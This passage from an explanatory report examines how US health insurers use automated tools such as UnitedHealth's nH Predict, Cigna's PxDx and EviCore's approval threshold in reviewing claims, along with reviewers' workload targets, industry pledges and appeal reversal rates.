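| Humana | Up 54% from 2020 to 2022 at long-term acute care hospitals | More than 16 times as high |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6% between 2019 and 2022. Its public denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone looking only at that figure would have missed the increase.

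These figures cover admissions to a facility, while the 1% target and most of the Lokken plaintiffs' complaints concern when a patient must leave. Riebel and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite the 22.7% as the share of cases in which UnitedHealth refused "continued" care that providers had found necessary. The Senate data could show that UnitedHealth was becoming stricter about post-acute care in general, but they contain no count of stays that ended on a predicted date.

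### Automation and the rise in denials

While these denials were rising, UnitedHealthcare was testing ways to automate its reviews. One model separated requests the company could approve automatically from those that needed a person. According to committee minutes from April 2021, reviews during testing had taken less time, and a larger share had ended in denial. The minutes attributed the increase in denials to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". At its next meeting, the committee discussed the cost of increasing manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division and tentatively approved the model.

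A second tool pointed the clinician to the important evidence in a file. Testers told the committee that it had saved six to ten minutes per request. According to the committee's minutes, the tool was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case", and the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, since a doctor who finds the relevant page sooner may judge the case just as well, but the doctor may also stop before reaching the page that favours the patient. Nobody appears to have had independent doctors examine the same files to find out which happened.

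Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that clinicians still made the denials when they used the first model, though they denied more requests with it. The staff called the data troubling regardless of whether the decisions came from predictive technology or human discretion.

The staff gave more weight to naviHealth's arrival. UnitedHealthcare planned in March 2021 to move post-acute care for its Medicare Advantage members to naviHealth, and the staff treated 2022, when denials were highest, as the first full year of the new arrangement. But UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began work on "certain" post-acute services for its plans in July 2019. Both accounts may be right if the company handed over the work in stages, but no one can match the rise in denials to the change of manager without the dates of each stage.

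NaviHealth's arrival and nH Predict are also separate possible causes of the rise in denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose for all three types of facility, but the company says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. If that is correct, something other than the tool was raising denials for those hospitals. The overall denial rate in 2022 was 22.7% and the rate for skilled nursing facilities was 12.6%, so the combined rate for the two types of hospital must have been above 22.7%.

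It is less clear whether staff used the tool for admissions to skilled nursing facilities. According to notes in a January 2022 naviHealth presentation, a coordinator completes nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they suggested that the algorithm made admission decisions. In its 2026 filing, the company says that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny admission and that coordinators have not used it for any part of admission reviews since May 2023. The date implies that coordinators did use it for some part before then. A current and a former employee had told Ross and Herman that naviHealth used the algorithm to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

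Written rules could have raised denials without any prediction. Until November 2023, naviHealth barred coordinators from approving skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes, and for some patients with dementia or wounds. Coordinators had to send those requests to a medical director. Two employees said the requests were usually denied, though neither knew the actual rate. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician.

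The pandemic is a weaker explanation. Medicare relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023, which may have changed which patients hospitals referred and how insurers responded. But UnitedHealthcare's 2022 rate was more than two and a half times its rate in 2019, before the pandemic, so a return to normal cannot explain the rise.

The other two insurers provide a rough comparison. CVS also developed several technologies to speed up or automate prior authorization in these years, and its reviewers could see the software's recommendations, but its denial rate stayed fairly level. It did require authorization for more care, with post-acute requests subject to its review growing by 57.5% while enrolment grew by roughly 40%.

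The subcommittee's staff could not establish how much Humana used automation to deny requests, although the company had employed naviHealth since 2017. They traced its increase in denials for long-term acute care hospitals to training sessions. In a December 2021 session, Humana stressed to its reviewers that such a hospital was a "high-cost intervention" and urged them to ask the recommending doctors "surprise questions" as a "gut check".

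## The insurers' defence of automated review

Cigna and UnitedHealth both say that critics have misdescribed their software. Cigna says PxDx checks low-cost services against published rules and pays most claims immediately. UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps staff and families plan for the end of a stay, while doctors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria. The industry also argues that somebody has to refuse wasteful care and that software makes doing so affordable.

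### Cigna's account of PxDx

Cigna says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that it covers only for certain diagnoses, such as dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D tests. A chemical peel can treat damaged skin or improve someone's appearance, and a diagnosis code is an easy way to tell which. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests. It considers the test unnecessary without one of them, citing research by the American Board of Internal Medicine. The coverage policies that PxDx applies are public, so a doctor can look them up before ordering a test.

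Cigna says PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials amount to less than 1% of all the company's claims. A doctor can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, in which case the system pays it automatically. Cigna also says that medical directors review the mismatched claims and will discuss them with the treating doctor, and that the savings go to its clients.

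Cigna (2024) asked a federal court in California to dismiss a proposed class action over PxDx, saying it had not used PxDx to deny the claims at issue for two of the four patients suing. According to a declaration by Julie Kessel, a Cigna doctor, one patient's plan did not cover her ultrasounds, and Cigna closed another's claim for a genetic test because it never received the medical records it had requested. Kessel's declaration is one party's evidence, but if she is right, patients can easily blame PxDx for a denial that had another cause.

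The other two patients had claimed for a vitamin D test and four spinal injections for a pinched nerve. Cigna argued that neither had pointed to anything in their plan that entitled them to payment or ruled out a process like PxDx. It did not dispute that PxDx had handled the injections, a more serious treatment than the examples on Cigna's website.

### What the 94% leaves out

Cigna doesn't say what period the 94% covers. If PxDx paid 94% of the claims it checked in the two months of 2022 when Cigna's doctors denied 300,000, those denials were the other 6%. PxDx would then have checked about 5 million claims (300,000 ÷ 0.06) and paid about 4.7 million of them without involving a doctor.

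Cigna's other percentage fits this estimate. If 300,000 denials were less than 1% of all claims, Cigna received more than 30 million claims in two months, or at least 1.7 for each of its 18 million members. That is plausible, so the reporters' count and Cigna's percentages may all be correct. But the estimate depends heavily on the payment rate, because PxDx would have checked 3 million claims if 90% were paid and 10 million if 97% were.

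The 94% figure is a fair answer to the charge that PxDx only denies claims. It doesn't address the complaint about the doctors, which concerns only the claims the system did not pay. PxDx could pay millions of claims correctly while medical directors signed denials of the rest without reading them.

Cigna says its PxDx process "ensures that medical directors review the claims where codes don't match", but Alan Muney, who designed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. In its court filing, Cigna relied on Muney's explanation of what PxDx was for but left that remark out of its description of the process.

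In a July press statement, Cigna (2023) also said that PxDx was "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)". In computing, an algorithm is any set of steps that leads from an input to a result, so matching codes against a list is one. Cigna has a better case that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, and a doctor or regulator can at least read a fixed list and challenge an entry in it. The label makes little difference to a patient whose file nobody opened, because a clerk with a printed copy of the list would have refused the same claim.

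### The comparison with Medicare

Cigna says it based PxDx largely on Medicare's methods. It says Medicare "will administratively deny" a claim if the doctor does not include a diagnosis code that Medicare's coverage guidelines accept. This seems to contradict ProPublica's statement that Medicare's automatic coding checks do not reject claims on medical grounds, but neither Cigna nor ProPublica quotes a Medicare rule.

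Cigna and ProPublica are probably describing different checks. Medicare screens bills for coding errors, such as two procedures that do not belong on the same bill, and ProPublica's description fits that screening. Medicare also limits coverage of some laboratory tests to listed diagnoses, and its contractors can automatically refuse a claim that has none of the listed codes. Cigna is therefore right that Medicare turns down some claims over a diagnosis code without anyone reading the patient's file, and ProPublica's description is too broad for everything Medicare automates.

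Even so, the comparison with Medicare does not fully support Cigna. Cigna describes the Medicare denial as administrative, so nobody claims that a doctor considered the patient. Nick van Terheyden's denial from Cigna carried a medical director's signature and gave a medical reason. Cigna presents its doctors' involvement as an advantage because it offers the treating physician a conversation with another doctor, which Medicare does not. This helps if the treating physician accepts the offer, but most of the advantage is lost if the Cigna doctor only clicked to approve a batch of denials.

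### Resubmitting the claim and paying the bill

Resubmission works well for clerical mistakes. If a doctor's office leaves out a diagnosis that is in the patient's record, it can add the code and Cigna will pay, without the patient having to make a medical argument. Cigna has not published how many denied claims return this way. According to ProPublica, an internal Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, though that figure may not include resubmissions.

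Updating the code does not help when the first code was accurate but the list was too narrow for the patient, because the doctor cannot honestly change the code. After the test confirmed van Terheyden's deficiency, his doctor might have been able to resubmit the claim with that diagnosis, but it is unclear whether anyone tried.

Cigna also says that most patients pay nothing extra after a PxDx denial, because a provider in the plan's network "should not bill them". It gives no figures for how many patients received bills anyway, and its assurance does not cover providers outside the network. Van Terheyden received a bill, and in a 2014 presentation on the nerve test, Cigna warned of a "potential for increased out of pocket costs". If an in-network doctor absorbs the cost, the doctor is not paid for a test that may have been necessary.

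A statement that the provider is responsible may not stop the bills either. Jocelyn Austin, a patient in New York, had such a statement from another insurer, Independent Health, according to a KFF Health News article that Truthout reprinted as *Health Insurers Walk Back on Pledge to Improve Denials Process*. Independent Health had approved her admission to an addiction treatment centre but later refused payment. The centre billed her for more than $12,000 and kept pressing her to pay. Independent Health said the services did not match what it had authorized and that an outside consultant had confirmed its findings. Austin's case did not involve PxDx, and her treatment cost far more than a blood test.

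### UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. It estimates the length of stay, how much function the patient may regain and the risk of a return to hospital. Patients benefit when the coordinator knows roughly when they are likely to leave, because the coordinator then has time to arrange home care, order safety devices or find them somewhere else to live.

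The company says coverage depends on a separate test that Congress wrote into law. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. A patient who needs therapy three times a week does not qualify, and neither does one who can get effective daily therapy at home. A patient may therefore fail the test while still weak, even if their doctor would like the stay to continue. NaviHealth's medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, in part with physicians who specialize in reviews for one type of facility.

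UnitedHealth also cites Medicare's regulator, which wrote in 2023 that utilization management, the industry's term for checking whether care is necessary, helps "reduce inappropriate utilization". UnitedHealth adds that Congress set up the private plans partly to control costs. Both points justify reviewing patients' stays, but neither amounts to approval of nH Predict.

UnitedHealth's account of how it uses nH Predict rests on declarations filed in its own defence, and their wording is narrower than it first appears. The company says that medical directors have "never" relied on the tool to deny prior authorization, meaning admission to a facility. For continued stays, which most of the plaintiffs are suing over, it says in the present tense that directors decide without relying on the tool. The difference may be unintentional. But the naviHealth director who decided on Frances Walter's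 continued stay for another insurer in 2019 cited her predicted length of stay, so a court would want to know when the current practice began.

UnitedHealth compares the coordinators' reviews with the periodic assessments that Medicare requires. The regulation it cites requires nursing facilities to assess patients on a schedule, starting no later than the eighth day, in order to be paid. This shows that regular checks are normal, but the regulation does not address an insurer choosing the date of a check partly from a forecast based on when similar patients went home.

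Medicare's criteria also leave room for judgment. Two doctors can disagree about whether a patient could manage "as a practical matter" at home, and a predicted date could decide a close case without appearing in the denial letter. UnitedHealth would have a stronger defence if it could show that directors reach the same decisions when they cannot see the prediction or the review date.

### Waste, cost and consistency

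Jeanette Thornton, who heads policy at AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says experts broadly agree that up to a quarter of American health care is wasteful at best and sometimes harmful (*AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, 2026). She also says that premiums would rise by an extra 5% a year without prior authorization.

Even if both figures are right, they support only having some kind of review. Thornton's 5% covers all prior authorization, including requests that clinicians examine carefully, so it does not show what employers would lose if doctors opened the file before signing a denial. The argument about harm is also weaker for PxDx, which reviews claims after the patient has had the treatment. It can protect only future patients, and only if their doctors stop ordering tests that Cigna refuses to pay for.

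The argument about cost is stronger. According to the presentation that ProPublica obtained, Cigna expected to save roughly $2.4 million a year by refusing 17,800 nerve tests, or about $135 a claim. A full review, at a few hundred dollars a claim, would have cost more than that. Such a review may also involve asking the treating doctor for records.

But Cigna had alternatives to fully reviewing each claim or having a doctor sign denials unread. It could have kept paying for the tests, returned mismatched claims to the doctor's office for a corrected code without issuing a medical verdict, or had a doctor open only the files in which the patient or physician disputed the code. Each would have cost money for tests or staff time, but because these options existed, the expense of full reviews does not by itself justify a medical denial that nobody has considered.

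Another merit of fixed rules is that they treat identical claims identically. Two medical directors may reach different conclusions from the same record, and one may be stricter when busy. But two patients with bone pain may look the same on a bill even though one has an illness, recorded only in the notes, that makes a vitamin D deficiency likely. Refusing to cover a vitamin D test for either patient is consistent, but it is unfair to the one with the illness. Automatic approvals carry less risk for patients than automatic denials, because a mistaken approval usually costs the plan money while the patient still gets the care.

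### The 2025 pledges

The industry has promised to use automation mainly to approve requests faster. In June 2025, insurers announced six voluntary commitments on prior authorization, with the Trump administration's backing. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, counted 58 insurers that signed, including Cigna and UnitedHealthcare.

Insurers say they already meet one commitment that directly concerns nominal review. In *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state insurance regulators by AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), the signatories promise that a "licensed and qualified clinician" will review every prior authorization denial based on medical necessity. The promise appears under a heading that includes the words "AI Limited to Approvals", and the signatories add that it "reflects existing practices". AHIP (2025) had called it "a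 standard already in place" in a letter to state legislators.

The commitment also would not cover the practices in the best-known disputes. It does not apply to PxDx, which reviews claims after treatment, and it may not apply to UnitedHealth's reviews of continued stays, which the company classes separately from prior authorization. The signatories also do not define "reviewed", so a clinician could arguably keep the promise while approving a denial without opening the record. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that some of the pledges depend entirely on insurers' voluntary compliance.

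The commitment on speed is more specific. From 2027, insurers are to give at least 80% of prior authorization approvals in real time, if the doctor submits the request electronically with all the necessary documents. AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) apply the target to approvals, but in BCBSA's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care* (2026), Kim Keck, the association's chief executive, spoke of answering 80% of electronic requests.

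If the target covers approvals only, software can approve the straightforward requests and leave every possible denial to a clinician. If it covers all requests, an insurer that could approve only 70% instantly would have to deny others instantly to reach 80%, leaving a clinician no time to review those denials. Either way, the target does not apply to requests sent on paper or by fax. A senior Medicare official said in June 2025 that these were still more than half of all requests, according to Truthout's reprint.

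By April 2026, insurers had reported results on a third commitment, to require prior authorization for fewer services. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced a reduction of 11%, or 6.5 million authorizations, and of more than 15% in Medicare Advantage. The figures come from the industry's own survey. AHIP did not say which services insurers had dropped or how the reductions differed between companies. The public dashboards that the head of CMS had suggested in 2025 did not exist a year later. The announcement included no figure for real-time approvals and no information on how clinicians reviewed denials.

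Doctors' organizations have seen less improvement. In TechTarget's *What providers really need to streamline prior authorizations*, Darryl Drevna of AMGA, which represents medical groups, said the volume of requests looked about the same as a year earlier. His impression and the industry's figure could both be right, because AHIP counted only medical services, while Drevna said demand for GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and weight loss, had added to his members' work. The president of the American Medical Association wants each insurer to publish its own figures, according to TechTarget's *Major payers say they cut prior authorizations by 11%*. That would make the industry's figure easier to check.

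There are also reasons to doubt that every insurer will follow through. Roll Call's *Major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025) reports that insurers made similar commitments in 2018 and 2023 that fell short of expectations. By July 2026, some signatories to the latest pledge said they would not carry out all of it. The promised reductions did not cover self-funded plans, but the pledge's reach grew in October 2026, when five large employers, including Amazon and Google, agreed to expand electronic prior authorization in their self-funded plans, according to Minemyer's *Amazon, Google among self-funded employers joining CMS' prior auth pledge* (2026).

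## Do workload targets and savings leave room for judgment?

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for more than sixteen years, says the company gave its doctors too little time to review cases properly. Her account appears in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), which ProPublica published with The Capitol Forum. She handled requests that doctors were supposed to consider individually, whereas former employees said directors denied PxDx claims in batches.

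### Debby Day and the dashboard

Nurses at Cigna could approve requests but not deny them, so Day received those a nurse wanted to deny or was unsure about. She was willing to deny care. Early in her time there, she noticed some doctors ordering costly immunoglobulin infusions where they made no medical sense, and she wrote a policy to limit them. She said the policy saved millions of dollars and that Cigna rewarded her with bonuses and stock options.

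Day said the files got worse after Cigna moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines. One nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound for a patient who had injured a hip. Another listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. A director could catch such mistakes only by checking the nurse's work against the medical record, and Day cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues.

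She said some of those colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's denial wording and moving on. Day and another former director said people at Cigna called this "click and close". Cigna replied that it did not know the phrase, would not tolerate the behaviour, and does not allow directors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation.

Each month, Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a dashboard that let them compare their totals with everyone else's. The dashboard gave each type of case a handle time. In early 2022, this was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna says the handle time was the average time its directors took to decide. Day and others understood it as the most they should spend.

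The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage score. In October 2020, Day's managers put her on a performance plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and told her she could lose her job if she failed. She refused to change how she worked. She later took several months of leave and retired in late spring 2022. In January of that year, only a third of her peers scored lower than she did, so a low score did not lead quickly to dismissal.

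Cigna calls Day a "disgruntled former employee" and says it found no wrongdoing when she complained internally. It says it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, not to evaluate directors. But it also told the reporters that managers might discuss the figure with a director who was far out of line with colleagues, and that Day's plan was meant to help her meet "the most basic standards".

Emails from the time support Day on this point. In February 2019, her boss wrote that the number of cases a director handled was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna says it did not tie directors' pay to denials or handle times. The email did not mention denials, so Cigna may be right that it never paid anyone to deny claims. Its statement about handle times is harder to accept, because the score appears to depend on them.

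### What a score of 70% requires

Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked out a formula from the dashboards for January and February 2022:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

For a doctor who handled several types of case, the reporters added up the minutes allotted to all of the doctor's cases. The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said that the formula might be wrong and that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but did not identify an error. A badly wrong formula would be unlikely to match so many scores.

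Suppose a director works 160 hours in a month, or 9,600 minutes, and handles only prior authorizations. A score of 70% requires 6,720 allotted minutes, which is 1,680 cases at four minutes each. That leaves 5.7 minutes of working time per case, and less if the hours include meetings and training.

Over an eight-hour day, this comes to 84 cases. If five of them need half an hour each, the director has about four minutes for each of the others. If twelve do, or one in seven, the director has 100 seconds for each of the rest. The target therefore left room for a few difficult cases a day, but a doctor with twelve would have had to rush the others or miss the target.

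Day's boss told her that the company had tried to allow extra time for more complicated cases. Setting a different handle time for each type of case helps only partly, because one scan request may come with two pages of notes and another with two hundred.

Cigna said the metric measured how much time a director spent on tasks involving medical judgment, compared with work such as meetings. This is consistent with the reporters' formula if handle times are true averages, because a staff-wide score of 70% would then mean that directors spent 70% of their hours on cases.

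An individual doctor's score can be misleading, though. A director who spends all 160 hours on prior authorizations, at eight minutes each, will finish 1,200 and score 50%. A colleague who takes four minutes on each but spends half the month in meetings will finish the same number and get the same score. A manager cannot tell from the score which director is reading carefully. Handle times based on averages could also shrink if directors hurried to raise their scores and Cigna then recalculated the averages. Everyone would then need to decide more cases to keep the same score.

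Day asked her managers how they measured quality. She said she and others wanted to know how often appeals overturned directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. On a call she recorded, her supervisor said "nobody's asking you not to do quality work" but insisted that her productivity had to rise. Neither her productivity score nor naviHealth's 1% target depended on whether decisions were correct.

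PxDx denials took far less time, at 1.2 seconds each, so Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours in total on 300,000 of them. Cigna set its four minutes for prior authorizations, which usually involve more evidence than a bill for a blood test. But even at half a minute each, the PxDx denials would have taken 2,500 hours.

### Whether speed favours denial

Cigna argues that a doctor in a hurry has no reason to deny claims, because "it would be far quicker to approve all claims". The company says a denial requires a deeper look at the clinical data, a letter, and sometimes a second opinion from a senior director or a call to the treating doctor. The reporters' formula gives equal credit for an approval and a denial, so it does not directly reward refusing care.

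Day said the opposite: "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." Another former director, who spoke anonymously, said denying was much faster because nurses supplied the wording to justify it. To approve the request instead, a director would first have to find a reason to disagree with the nurse.

Cigna may be right about claims in general, and the former directors may be right about the ones they saw. Nurses had already approved the requests they thought were clear, so many of the files that reached a director came with a recommendation to deny. Under time pressure, the easiest course is to accept the nurse's recommendation. If nurses had sent directors draft approvals, the same pressure would probably have produced more approvals.

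Cigna could test this with its records. For cases in which a nurse recommended denial, it could compare how long directors took when they agreed and when they overruled the nurse. It could also check whether directors with high scores overruled nurses less often.

Cigna's argument does not work for PxDx as former employees described it. A doctor who can deny 50 claims in ten seconds is not writing letters or calling anyone, so approving the claims would not save time.

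### The economics of a $350 denial

If processing a denial by hand costs $300, in line with what former executives told ProPublica, an insurer that reviews and refuses a $350 claim saves $50. If reviewers approve more than about one such claim in seven, the insurer spends more on the reviews than it saves from the denials, and would do better to pay every claim without review.

Signing denials in batches removes most of that cost. The insurer then saves nearly the full $350, whether or not the patient needed the test, unless somebody challenges the denial. The average saving per denial is

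$350 × (1 − share of patients who appeal × share of appeals they win)

An internal Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for patients suing over PxDx, alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. The table combines these two appeal rates, and a hypothetical 50% rate for comparison, with a range of assumed reversal rates.

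| Reversal rate | Saving if 0.2% appeal | Saving if 5% appeal | Saving if 50% appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $350.00 | $350.00 | $350.00 |
| 50% | $349.65 | $341.25 | $262.50 |
| 80% | $349.44 | $336.00 | $210.00 |
| 100% | $349.30 | $332.50 | $175.00 |

If 5% of patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer still keeps 95% of the savings from its denials. A successful appeal helps the patient who filed it but gives the insurer little financial reason to be more careful with the next denial.

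The table leaves out several factors that would reduce the saving. If each appeal cost $300 to handle, the 5% who appeal would reduce the average saving by another $15. Resubmissions matter more, because Cigna automatically pays a claim that a doctor resubmits with a new code if that code is on its list. If a third of denied claims were resubmitted and paid, the saving would fall by a third. Insurers also usually negotiate laboratory prices below the billed amount, which would reduce the saving further.

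Ron Howrigon, the former Cigna executive, described the temptation: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Cigna says PxDx pays 94% of the claims it checks, and if that is right, the company did not go that far. Employers and regulators would also soon object to an insurer that refused everything. These pressures limit how many claims an insurer denies, but they do little for a patient whose unusual circumstances do not fit the list.

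The doctor's time probably accounts for a small part of the few hundred dollars. At an assumed $200 an hour, four minutes of a medical director's time costs about $13. Most of the rest presumably pays for entering the claim, screening by a nurse, obtaining records and handling letters. Having a doctor open a file the insurer already holds could therefore cost much less than the full manual process. But for a routine blood test, the insurer may hold little more than the bill, so the doctor would have to request the records to learn anything useful.

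### The decision to add the nerve test

When Cigna decided in 2014 to add a nerve test to the PxDx list, the savings depended on processing denials cheaply. Officials expected to save about $2.4 million a year, but processing the 17,800 extra denials by hand at $300 each would have cost $5.3 million.

Appeals would hardly have changed the calculation. If 5% of those patients had appealed, there would have been 890 appeals a year. If all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have reduced the savings by about $120,000, plus the cost of handling them.

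The officials' presentation did warn that the denials would "create a negative customer experience". ProPublica reports no estimate from the presentation of how many of the 17,800 would have needed the test. That figure would show whether Cigna was cutting waste or refusing necessary care.

Alan Muney, who designed PxDx, told ProPublica that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". The published numbers make this plausible. If Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims every two months, or 1.8 million a year, the savings would be about $240 million a year at $135 per claim and $630 million at $350. Over ten years at that rate, the total would be between $2.4 billion and $6.3 billion. This estimate assumes that the two months in 2022 were typical, and it does not subtract denials that Cigna later reversed.

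### Who keeps the savings

Muney's remark was about the savings to private insurance. Cigna says the savings from PxDx go to its clients and their members: "Our company does not profit by denying claims – period." The patients' complaint alleges that PxDx saves Cigna money by refusing claims it used to pay and by cutting the cost of human review. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied this paragraph of the complaint in one sentence, without saying whether it disputed the savings themselves or only that they went to Cigna.

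When an insurer bears the risk for the coverage it sells, refusing a $350 claim saves it up to $350. Federal law limits how much of that saving it can keep, because insurers must generally spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums, depending on the market, on care and quality improvement, and refund any shortfall. Lower claims may also hold down later premiums. Cigna sells both insured and self-funded plans, according to its *Funding Solutions for Health Plans*, so its statement is too broad if it covers both.

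When a claim is denied in a self-funded plan, the employer gets the direct saving. According to Morningstar's *The Cigna Group*, Cigna serves employers primarily through self-funding. Three of the patients suing over PxDx had coverage through Sunrun, Lennar Homes and Anywhere Real Estate, in plans that Cigna says it administered. If those employers funded the claims themselves, they received the direct savings from the denials.

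An administrator may still take a share of the savings. Aetna's *Large Group, National, Public & Labor Self-Funded Medical Underwriting (UW) Disclosures* (2026) describes a program that checks claims for errors, improper billing and services that are not medically necessary. Aetna keeps a percentage of what the program saves the employer. The document's example uses an illustrative 30% fee, so $1,000 in denied charges earns Aetna $300. On the same terms, denying a $350 test would earn Aetna $105 and save the employer $245, while paying the claim would earn Aetna no such fee. Aetna says some of these reviews involve nurses and medical records, so a person may still examine a case when Aetna earns a fee from the savings. The document does not cover Cigna's fees for PxDx.

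AGG, a law firm representing healthcare providers who are suing Cigna, says the company takes a percentage of the difference between what providers charge and what it pays them. This is the closest evidence on whether Cigna earns a fee when a doctor denies a claim as medically unnecessary, but it does not show that Cigna does, because the lawsuit is about underpayment of claims.

Some administrators also carry part of the employer's risk. Cigna's *Shared Administration Repricing active accounts* (2026) says that Cigna reviews care in one program for self-funded plans and may also provide stop-loss insurance, which reimburses a plan once its claims pass an agreed limit. Cigna would then have a direct financial interest in very expensive claims, though a single blood test would rarely affect whether claims reach the limit.

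Administrators commonly charge employers a fixed monthly fee per employee. If an administrator spends less on doctors and nurses to review claims, it keeps the difference until the employer negotiates a lower fee. This gives it a reason to prefer nominal review even when the employer keeps all the savings from refused care.

### EviCore's adjustable threshold

Prior authorization involves larger sums. A heart catheterization costs around $3,500, so an insurer can pay a doctor to review the request and still save money if the doctor denies it. EviCore, which Cigna has owned since 2018, reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Aetna. In a 2024 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that EviCore could increase denials by changing how many requests its staff reviewed.

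EviCore uses an algorithm to estimate how likely each request is to be approved. The algorithm can approve requests but cannot deny them. Requests that score below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final denial. Some insiders called the algorithm "the dial", and five former employees said EviCore could move the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the algorithm would approve a request that scored 85%, but at 95% it would send the same request to a reviewer.

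Suppose that 200 of 1,000 requests score between 75% and 95%, with an average of 85%. At the lower threshold, all 200 patients get approval automatically. At the higher one, reviewers would refuse about 30 of them if the scores are accurate. Those 30 patients would lose their approval because EviCore moved the threshold, even though their medical condition is the same.

A doctor may examine each of those 30 cases carefully, so the threshold alone does not make the review nominal. But these cases would otherwise have been approved automatically, which complicates the idea that human review protects patients. Some of the extra denials may be correct, since a reviewer can notice an inappropriate request that the algorithm would have approved.

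Former employees said EviCore often moved the threshold for financial reasons. They said it sometimes raised denials without telling the insurer, because it was not saving enough to justify its contract. It could also lower them when doctors or employers complained. A Cigna spokesperson, answering for EviCore, said the company used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and based its decisions solely on clinical guidelines. Both accounts of the software can be accurate, since it only approves requests, but the spokesperson's statement does not cover how EviCore chooses which requests it will not approve automatically.

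Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate, but it still has to show results to keep them as clients. It promised insurers a return of $3 for every $1 they spent on its services. Under its more lucrative risk contracts, EviCore takes responsibility for the cost of a type of care. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore cuts that to $9 million, EviCore keeps the $1 million or shares it with the insurer. Medicare also pays contractors based on savings in a pilot program.

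Dave Jones, the former California insurance commissioner, said that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any rule. He was more troubled by contracts that reward lower spending, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request. Cigna's spokesperson said the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. That separation may protect reviewers from direct pressure over a particular case, but the threshold still determines which cases they see.

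Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies who joined EviCore in 2018, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. She often handled requests outside her specialty and left after nine months. EviCore said its clinical staff had high satisfaction and retention.

In Arkansas, which publishes such figures, EviCore had turned down almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021. The rate for Medicare Advantage was about 7% in 2022. The comparison is rough because EviCore handles specialized and expensive care, which insurers are more likely to question. The company says it most often denies requests because doctors leave out necessary information.

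Reviews can save money without a denial, too. EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid program in 2019 that requests for heart scans had fallen by 38% in just over a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says doctors order fewer inappropriate tests when they know the latest evidence. Doctors say the difficulty of dealing with EviCore also discourages legitimate requests. The drop fits both explanations, and denial rates don't include patients whose doctors never submit a request.

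A careful reviewer can also reach the wrong answer by following a poor guideline. In a 2018 audit, Medicare's regulator found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients by not keeping its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore retrained its staff.

Little John Cupp, a welder in Ohio, was 61 when EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization. His doctor then ordered a cheaper stress test, which EviCore approved. In March 2022, about 36 hours after the test, Cupp died of cardiac arrest. Of four cardiology experts ProPublica asked to look at his case, three thought the catheterization was appropriate, and one would have started with the stress test.

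## Are the denials wrong? What reversals on appeal show

Critics usually cite the reversal rate, the share of appealed denials that an insurer or outside reviewer overturns, because evidence about review times and targets cannot show how many denials were wrong. The rate is very high in Medicare Advantage. But patients appeal only a small minority of denials, and insurers sometimes reverse a decision for reasons other than error.

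### The inspector general's figures for June 2024

In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General, which audits the programs of the federal health department (HHS), published two reports on admissions to post-acute care. It collected data from 19 Medicare Advantage companies on requests from a single month, June 2024. These companies covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of everyone in such plans, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care.

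According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused necessary care to some patients, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

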